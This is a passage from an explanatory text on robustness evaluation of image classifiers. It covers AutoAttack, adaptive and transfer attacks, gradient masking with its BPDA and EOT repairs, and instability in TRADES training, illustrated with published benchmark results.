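An untargeted attack on either of these losses moves toward whichever wrong class is closest at each step. A targeted attack keeps to one wrong class, and the tester repeats it for several. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted ones. Outside MNIST, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, and for one network accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Targeting may not account for all of this gain, because the targeted attack had almost twice as many runs. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually stronger.

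### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with every setting fixed in advance so that the result doesn't depend on how well the tester tunes the attacks.

- **APGD on cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **APGD on targeted DLR** makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine targets and 100 steps each.
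- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box, so that it explores widely before smaller steps refine the result. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it didn't do so at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found.

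Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early at a lower loss, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein compared APGD on cross-entropy with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. Across all the loss functions tested, when PGD did better than APGD, it was mainly the version with steps of 2ε, which behaves more like random search than gradient ascent.

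AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose a network is tested on ten images, and one attack fools it on images 1 to 4 while another fools it on images 3 to 7. Separately, the attacks leave accuracies of 60% and 50%. Together they fool the network on seven images, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had recommended this rule, which takes the best attack for each image instead of the best attack on average.

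### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences, not counting those with random components. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. The remaining network's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had tested it with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

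The table lists some CIFAR-10 results at a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| FGSM with random start | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
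| Free training | 46.2% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first four methods lose only three to five points. Changing only the attack's loss, from cross-entropy to targeted DLR, moves adversarial interpolation and bilateral training from far above PGD training in the ranking to below it.

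No single attack was reliable on all 49 networks. Cross-entropy APGD fell short of the best individual result by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59, and targeted DLR by less than 12. On MNIST, Square Attack did better than the three gradient attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard also lists each model's best known accuracy, because other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

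### Attacks built for one defence

A fixed set of attacks can't suit every defence. The k-winners-take-all defence, for example, keeps only the largest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes. AutoAttack left one such network with 18.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another, which combined the defence with adversarial training, to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image.

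The attack must be adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, much as they would need fresh test data.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with known techniques. The table gives five results on CIFAR-10, four at a budget of 8/255 and one, for error-correcting codes, at 0.031.

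| Defence | What it does | Original tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Averages outputs over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training, integrated | Checks a classifier's answer with a robust detector | 30% | 11% |
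| Asymmetrical training, generative | Classifies with the detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

Some of the robustness that remained came from ordinary adversarial training. The network used with mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy without that defence, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net's 32% was worse than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same architecture. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used to train ME-Net was too weak. A weak attack can therefore produce a less robust network during training and then hide that weakness during testing.

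The attackers at first expected the asymmetrical defence to resist them, but the loss originally used to test it was flawed. The generative version of the defence has one detector per class and picks the class with the highest score. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the scores are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct, adding 4 to each gives (9, 7, 5). The loss rises from 3 to 7, but the defence still picks the first class, so even a perfect optimiser could fail with this loss. The new attack instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the highest score among all the other classes, and repeated this for each wrong class.

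Researchers disagree about how far adaptive attacks can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they can't be, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced A³, a tool that tunes an attack to a given defence using components of earlier adaptive attacks. In tests on 24 defended models, A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten and was about as strong or stronger on the others. This shows that a program can reuse known techniques, but it could still fail against a defence that takes a new idea to break.

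Later attacks have also exposed gaps in AutoAttack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites one called Margin Decomposition, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition addresses imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the attack away from better alterations. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. In a review of the field, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, after a decade in which adaptive attacks broke one proposed defence after another.

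### Comparing attacks fairly

Testers can't easily tell from published results which of the many attacks is strongest. A paper that introduces an attack usually reports that it beats earlier ones, but each paper uses its own settings and number of passes through the network. *AttackBench* (2024) gives all attacks the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and measures how close each comes to the optimal solution. It also found implementation faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

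A fault in an attack's code can make a defence look strong. When testing one of the thirteen defences they studied, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy but on over 32% with the margin loss, an unusually large difference. The defence's code had left out PGD's sign operation, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one.

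A tester might try to judge an attack's strength by monitoring it as it runs. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, Durgule followed 3,000 correctly classified images and tracked the loss, the agreement between successive gradients and the step at which the network first misclassified the image.

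Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and gradient agreement. The number of attack steps before an image was misclassified separated them better, which is to be expected because an image that is never misclassified within 20 steps counts as robust under that run. The experiment covers only one small architecture, but it supports the warning that a smooth attack isn't necessarily a strong one. Durgule also took the levelling-off of the loss as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because fixed-step PGD often levels off below the loss that APGD reaches.

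### When a stronger attack stops helping

The two versions of the asymmetrical defence kept 11% and 37% accuracy after the new attack. Tramèr and colleagues gave reasons to think that a better attack would not lower these figures much. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. The defence was also simple, with no obvious source of misleading gradients. Their attack was simple too, which left less room for mistakes. These reasons are stronger together, since extra steps can't correct a bad loss function.

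We can check an attack's strength directly when a network has a proven minimum robustness. One MNIST network in the AutoAttack study came with a proof that at least 93.32% of the test images have no adversarial example within a budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack left the network with 93.96% accuracy, so a stronger attack within that budget could lower the figure by at most 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images.

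## What does a transfer attack measure?

A transfer attack tests a target model with adversarial examples computed on a different model, the source. The result therefore depends on the source as well as on the target's robustness.

### The protocol

1. Choose a source model with known weights. It may be a public network, a copy of the target trained from new random weights, or a network trained to imitate the target's answers.
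2. Run a white-box attack on the source for each test image, within the budget ε.
3. Save the altered images as ordinary image files.
4. Feed the files to the target without further changes.
5. Report the share of images that the target still classifies correctly.

Step 3 rounds every pixel value to a whole number, which can remove part of a carefully tuned alteration. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) recommends this step because several studies skip it, even though a real attacker would often have to submit a saved image.

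### One target and six sources

Mądry and colleagues attacked their wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with examples from six other networks. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. The table gives its accuracy at a budget of 8/255, with seven steps for PGD.

| Source | FGSM examples | PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Small network, FGSM training | 86.6% | 86.8% |
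| Small network, PGD training | 73.3% | 72.1% |
| Wide network, ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Wide network, FGSM training | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Wide network, PGD training | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 56.1% | 50.0% |

Replacing an ordinarily trained wide source network with a PGD-trained one lowers the target's accuracy from 86.0% to 64.2%, even though the target, test images, budget and attack stay the same. A tester who used only the ordinarily trained source would have concluded that the target was almost immune.

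A white-box attack with the same seven steps lowers accuracy 14 points more than a transfer attack from the best source in the table. With 20 steps, it lowers accuracy to 45.8%.

The attack's loss function can also matter much more for a transfer attack than for a white-box one. On this target, a white-box attack with a margin loss left 46.8% accuracy, almost the same as 20-step PGD. When Mądry and colleagues computed the examples on the separately trained copy, the margin loss left 78.7% and PGD left 64.2%. One possible reason is that the usual form of this margin loss stops changing once the source model misclassifies the image, so the altered image ends just past the source's decision boundary. The target's boundary may lie a little further on.

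More computation on the source network doesn't guarantee a stronger transfer attack. On MNIST, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts on a copy of the target left the target with 95.7% accuracy, while a single FGSM step on a network with a different architecture left it with 95.4%.

The source doesn't always make such a large difference. For the ImageNet network trained on one-step examples, Tramèr and colleagues found error rates between 35.2% and 36.3% with four sources. A tester can't know in advance whether a target will behave like this one or like the CIFAR-10 network, so a single source is a poor basis for a claim of robustness.

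### Why adversarial examples transfer

One explanation is that separately trained models have similar input gradients, so an alteration that raises the source's loss tends to raise the target's loss too.

In this example, the target is the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5). The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) has the label +1, and the budget is 0.2. An attacker who knows only a source model moves each coordinate against the sign of the source's weight. Each move lowers the target's margin if the source's and target's weights have the same sign there, and raises it if the signs differ. The table shows the effect of three sources that all classify the original input correctly.

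| Source weights | Signs shared with target | Source's margin after attack | Target's margin after attack | Target's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 1) | 3 of 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | wrong |
| (2, −1, −0.5) | 2 of 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | right |
| (1, 1, −0.5) | 1 of 3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | right |

The attack fools every source, but only the first source's example also fools the target. The second source's weights differ from the target's only in the sign of one weight, and that difference is enough to make its example fail on the target.

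When a model has many inputs, an attack can transfer even if the source's weights only partly agree with the target's. Suppose the target has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and the source matches 60% of their signs. At a budget of 8/255, the white-box attack shifts the target's sum by 0.96. The transferred attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of that shift, or about 0.19. Random signs would typically shift the sum by only about 0.02. A transferred attack can therefore be much weaker than a white-box attack and still fool a target with small margins.

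Mądry and colleagues found evidence for this account on MNIST. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured the angle between their gradients on each image. The gradients of ordinarily trained pairs were somewhat correlated. After FGSM training, the correlation was much weaker, and the second network classified more of the transferred examples correctly. The second network's loss also started to rise later, and rose more slowly, along the path from the clean image to the altered one. But FGSM training changed the networks in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that gradient alignment caused the difference.

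Another explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see. For example, if a faint texture appears in most photographs of cats, two networks may both learn to use it. An attacker could then fool both by adding the texture to a photograph of a dog. This theory can also explain the first one, because networks that use the same features tend to have similar gradients.

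Both accounts fit the CIFAR-10 results. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary wide source lowered the PGD-trained target's accuracy by only 1.3 points. Adversarial training may have stopped the target from relying on features that a small alteration can reverse, which would also have made the target's gradients differ from the source's.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten theories of transfer and note that researchers tested most of them with large budgets or on undefended targets. They match existing attacks to the theories and use each attack's failure against robust networks to discuss the theory behind it. Nearly all the transfer attacks fail, so these failures are weak evidence for choosing between the theories. Against one adversarially trained network, an attack they link to gradient similarity succeeded on 1.7% of images, and one they link to non-robust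 features succeeded on 2.7%.

Models also differ in some details of their gradients. Wang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, then tried the examples on VGG-16, an older type of network. One FGSM step produced error rates of 49.2% on ResNet-50 and 54.6% on VGG-16. Ten smaller steps produced error rates of 99.6% on ResNet-50 but only 36.5% on VGG-16, apparently because the longer attack had tailored the altered images to peculiarities of ResNet-50.

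Many transfer attacks therefore average gradients to reduce the influence of such peculiarities. The momentum method MI-FGSM keeps a running sum g of past gradients and follows its sign:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, x ← clip(x + α · sign(g))

where μ sets how quickly old gradients fade and the clipping keeps x within the budget. With momentum, the ten-step attack caused 57.9% errors on VGG-16. Other methods average over nearby points or over shifted, resized and rotated versions of the image, and the best of these caused more than 95%. But CIFAR-10 shows that plain PGD can also transfer extremely well. Seven-step PGD examples from Mądry's ordinary wide network left an ordinary small network with 1.4% accuracy, compared with 1.2% under a white-box attack.

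### A second upper bound on robust accuracy

A transferred example that stays within the perturbation budget and fools the target model is a valid adversarial example, so a transfer attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, just as a white-box attack does. A high bound may mean that the target is robust or that the source model was a poor choice.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. This rule is also useful when one of the attacks is a transfer attack. Suppose a tester has ten images that the target model classifies correctly before any attack.

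| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Transfer | 3, 4 | 80% |
| Both together | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |

The transfer attack lowers the joint score to 60%, which the averages alone don't show because 80% is a looser bound than 70%. On image 4, the white-box attack missed an adversarial example within the budget, even though it had the target's gradients.

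This kind of white-box failure is visible even in the average accuracy of Mądry's ordinary wide network. Seven-step white-box PGD left the network with 4.1% accuracy, but images made by running the same attack on a separately trained copy reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The white-box attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for about 400 of the 10,000 test images. A larger gap in the same direction is a common sign of gradient masking.

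### The 2017 competition

The NIPS 2017 competition on defences against adversarial attacks was a large transfer test. In the first round, the organisers tested each defence on attacks from other competitors, who had no access to the defence's weights. Tramèr and colleagues won that round with ensemble adversarial training.

Winning showed that their network resisted the attacks its competitors had submitted, but not that it would resist someone with its weights.

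Tramèr and colleagues released the network after the first round, so competitors could then attack it white-box. Most of the top defences in the final round also built on it. Publishing a defence's weights can therefore weaken evidence from earlier transfer tests, because attackers can craft adversarial examples on the published network and use them against similar defences derived from it.

### Transfer attacks on robust ImageNet networks

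Djilani and colleagues tested modern transfer attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255. Their main source model for the single-model attacks was an ordinarily trained wide ResNet. LGV, one of the strongest attacks, continues training the source model at a high learning rate to produce several slightly different versions, then attacks them in turn. It succeeded on 90.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 2.9% against an adversarially trained one.

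The next table shows attack success rates against five robust networks. The first three had standard adversarial training, and the last two are newer designs trained with much more data augmentation. Square Attack and AutoAttack don't need a source model because they attack the target directly.

| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
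| ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 15.1% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.6% | 0.9% | 8.9% | 28.0% |
| Swin-L | 0.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

Transfer attacks miss most of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. On the ResNet-50, AutoAttack's success rate is 15 times that of LGV, a transfer attack. Transfer attacks also fail to rank the networks properly. MI-FGSM has the same success rate on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2, while AutoAttack's success rates on the two differ by almost eight percentage points.

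In a separate experiment, where MI-FGSM's initial success rate on the robust ResNet-50 was higher, at 10.5%, running five times as many steps raised it only to 12.7%. Using a robust source model raised success against robust targets by about six points on average, but the strongest results were still well below AutoAttack's.

One defence did much worse in the transfer tests than its AutoAttack score suggested. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one and ranked second on the RobustBench leaderboard among all the defences. Several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against the older, much less robust ResNets. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary component made it vulnerable, because their source networks were also ordinary. If so, the transfer score partly reflects how similar the target is to the source.

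Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a reasonable guide to black-box robustness, except for combined defences. Inferring white-box robustness from black-box robustness is much less safe. A transfer attack may succeed only 1% of the time against a model that an attacker with the weights can fool 26% or 43% of the time.

### What counts as a success

Studies of transfer attacks use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Suppose a target model classifies 60 of 100 clean images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify three of those 60 and changes its answer on four of the other 40 from one wrong class to another.

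| Definition | Used by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all altered images that the target misclassifies | Wang and colleagues | 43% |
| Share of all images whose answer changes | Djilani and colleagues | 7% |
| Share of initially correct images that become wrong | *DUMB and DUMBer* | 5% |

The first definition can make a failed attack look fairly successful, and this probably happens in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. It runs over a hundred transfer attacks, mostly from the same ResNet-50, and its targets include one adversarially trained network. This network had error rates of 39.7–40.8% under 12 of the 27 gradient-based attacks, while VGG-16's error rates under the same 12 ranged from 36.5% to 72.6%. Most of the robust network's errors were probably on images it already misclassified before the attack.

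The benchmark also shows that an average over attacks can leave out large differences. The 27 gradient-based attacks caused an average error rate of 42.8% on the adversarially trained network, while a method called DRA caused 70.8%. DRA keeps the attack and fine-tunes the source network so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class more closely. The benchmark runs methods of this type with MI-FGSM by default, and MI-FGSM caused only 40.6% errors from the unmodified source. Changing the source can therefore change the error rate by about 30 percentage points here, even when both versions start from the same ordinary network.

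Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong answer, transfer far less often than attacks that can produce any wrong answer. One of the best targeted attacks, Everywhere Attack, succeeded on 99.8% of images against the source network, 64.2% against VGG-16 and 0.2% against the adversarially trained network. A low targeted success rate doesn't mean high accuracy, because the network may still give other wrong answers.

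Wang and colleagues found further problems in the way researchers compare attacks. When they ran the attacks under the same settings, several newer ones did worse than an older method, VMI-FGSM. Researchers had also compared attacks of different types directly, although an attacker can often combine them. Two studies that both use "ResNet-50" as the source may have used different weights, because a widely used software library updated its ResNet weights with a training recipe that makes them more robust. The benchmark's budget of 16/255 is four times the one that Djilani and colleagues used, so success rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

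### When adversarial training seems to backfire

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training helps when the attacker's source model differs from the target model in realistic ways. They used three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. The source and target could differ in the origin of their training images (Bing or Google), architecture (three types) and class balance (four levels). With ten training methods, this gave 240 kinds of target for each task and about 130,000 evaluations in total.

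They measured the benefit of each training method by how much it reduced the attack's success rate:

mitigation = (success before − success after) / success before

The result was negative in 20.5% of evaluations, meaning the trained network was more vulnerable than the ordinary one. But this measure exaggerates small changes. The mitigation is −50% if training raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 3%, but only +12.5% if training lowers it from 80% to 70%. Almost three quarters of the negative results came from attacks that had succeeded on less than about 20% of images to begin with.

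Marchiori and colleagues also report that failures were concentrated where the source and target differed. Pairs that differed in all three respects produced 28.7% of the failures, but they make up 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 25% of all pairs, so they failed only slightly more often than average. Pairs that matched in all three respects make up 4.2% of all pairs and produced 1.6% of the failures. Adversarial training therefore seems more dependable against a well-matched source, but the effect of mismatch is smaller than it looks from the raw shares.

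The experiment is also a weak test of min-max training. It altered only 20% of the training images, and most methods used examples prepared in advance instead of attacking the current weights at every step. Three of the nine alternatives to ordinary training used only noise or simple image changes. The attacker never used an adversarially trained source, although the CIFAR-10 results suggest that such a source can do much more damage to a robust target.

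The choice of source model affects individual claims of robustness in the same way. Yan and colleagues include transfer attacks in their study of the Muon optimiser to reflect real-world risks. Their Muon-trained WRN-34-10 had 83.2% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under a white-box attack at 8/255. A transfer accuracy close to 83% would show that one source's examples had little effect on this network. Its robust accuracy would still be at most 46.7%, and a transfer attack could lower that limit only by causing errors on images that the white-box attack had missed.

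## How can gradient masking be told from real robustness?

A gradient attack can fail because the model has no adversarial example within the budget, or because its gradients don't lead to the ones that exist. Papernot and colleagues (2017) described the second case as gradient masking, where a defence lacks "useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Masking can arise by accident, as in one-step training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design makes masking inevitable, and called the effect obfuscated gradients.

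### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient and their repairs

A defence has shattered gradients if it contains a step with no usable derivative, or if numerical errors make the computed gradient wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value of 0.52 still gives 0.5 after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But raising the value to 0.56 gives 0.6, which may change the predicted class.

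The repair is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step g changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and applies it to the original pixel value, 0.52. If increasing that pixel raises the loss, a budget of 0.04 lets the attacker move it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

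Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time, for example by resizing the image at random. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw. The repair, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages gradients over many draws of the random transformation t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Suppose the true derivative for one pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 100 gradients has the right sign 84% of the time.

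Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defences that run a network many times in a row, for example to clean the image before classifying it. The chain behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. An attacker can avoid this problem with a change of variables, writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, without differentiating through the cleaning loop.

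### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these repairs on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences had all been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without formal proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defence | Kind of gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
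| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
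| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, for most of these defences. It was 0.015 for cascade training, and input transformations and Defense-GAN had ℓ2 budgets, so the accuracies can't be ranked against each other. Defense-GAN's 55% is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The defence replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the model can produce. These would defeat the defence if it found replacements perfectly, because it would leave them unchanged, but its imperfect search disrupts the attack.

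The original tests often left out attacks that would have worked. The designers of random resizing dismissed averaging over many random patterns as computationally impossible. EOT used this averaging and lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off signals inside the network, had been tested only against one-step attacks. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to break it.

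Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack. BPDA lowered that to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD training without the encoding. The original results already suggested gradient masking, because examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, more than the white-box attack did.

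### What the five signs can prove

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients, and many researchers have since used them as a checklist:

1. One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget don't succeed on every image.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
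5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Any of these signs is good evidence that an attack is failing, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it works. For example, suppose a model has true robust accuracy r, accuracy W under a white-box attack and accuracy B under a black-box attack. Both attacks give upper bounds on r, so W ≥ r and B ≥ r. If B < W, then r < W, so the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. If W < B, we still know only that r ≤ W. With W = 50% and B = 80%, r could be 10%, because both attacks may be weak.

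When a one-step attack beats a many-step one, the cause may be the many-step attack's settings rather than gradient masking. On a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst case exactly, but PGD from the unaltered image with ten steps of ε/20 gets only halfway there, so it does worse even though the gradients are perfect. A many-step attack beating FGSM doesn't rule out masking, because the many-step attack can still get stuck short of the worst case.

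An attacker with no limit on how much the image can change can replace it with one from another class, so an unlimited attack that fails must be faulty. But success without a limit is only weak evidence that the attack can find the few adversarial examples inside a small box around the image. Sampling the 100,000 or more random points that Athalye and colleagues suggest is also a weak test, because random noise seldom fools even undefended networks.

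In the budget test, a larger box contains every alteration in the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. A measured curve that barely falls is suspicious, but one that falls steadily could still lie far above the true curve.

### Noise that passes the checklist

Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five signs of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) added the noise to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and attacked it with ten-step PGD, first using ordinary gradients and then using gradients averaged over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives accuracies on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255.

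| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | (no randomness to average) |
| Noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise in the layer outputs | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Adding noise to the weights seemed to increase robustness by almost ten points. Averaging the gradients lowered the noisy network's measured robustness by 16 points, leaving it less robust than the network without noise. A vision transformer showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

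The 16-point drop is strong evidence of masking. The claim that noise made the network *less* robust is less certain, because the averaged attack computed 25 times as many gradients as the attack on the plain network, and a longer attack might also have lowered the plain network's accuracy somewhat. Popovic and colleagues also took the checklist result from the original paper and didn't repeat the five checks on their own networks. Still, the case shows that researchers shouldn't treat the checklist as sufficient, and Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that it might not cover every case.

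### Masking that depends on the random seed

Some TRADES training runs produce gradient masking, even though TRADES has no random component at test time and no step that breaks the gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. The table compares two of these runs.

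| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks better on clean accuracy and PGD, but it is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reveals that PGD overstates the unstable network's robustness.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. How often this happened depended on β, the weight of the robustness term in TRADES. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate tested. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs fell from ten at a batch size of 128 to seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, a common choice, at most one run in ten was unstable. These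 results don't discredit TRADES in general, but a good PGD score from one run doesn't establish that another run is robust.

They used two measurements to detect masking during training. The first-order stationary condition, FOSC, estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point where the attack stopped. If g is the gradient at that point xᵏ, then under an ℓ∞ budget

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (xᵏ − x) · g

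For example, take two pixels, a budget of 0.1 and a gradient of (2, −1). If the attack stops after raising both pixels by 0.1, FOSC is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is the gain the gradient predicts from moving the second pixel to the other edge of its range. If the attack had already moved it there, FOSC would be zero.

The other measurement, step-wise gradient cosine similarity, compares the signs of the gradients at different steps of the same attack. A low value means the attack keeps changing direction. In the unstable run, both measurements changed sharply in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD hardly moved.

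However, FOSC cannot distinguish a network on which the attack has converged properly from one whose gradients have vanished. It shrinks with the gradient, so it is near zero in both cases. It suits the rugged loss surfaces in this study better than the flat ones that very confident networks can produce.

The instability appears to come from the robustness term. When it began, that term's gradient with respect to the weights spiked repeatedly, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed steady. For a few epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, much as in label leaking. Some runs later recovered without help, with a small drop in clean training accuracy. To prompt such a recovery, Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC crosses a threshold.

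### Ensembles that defeat AutoAttack

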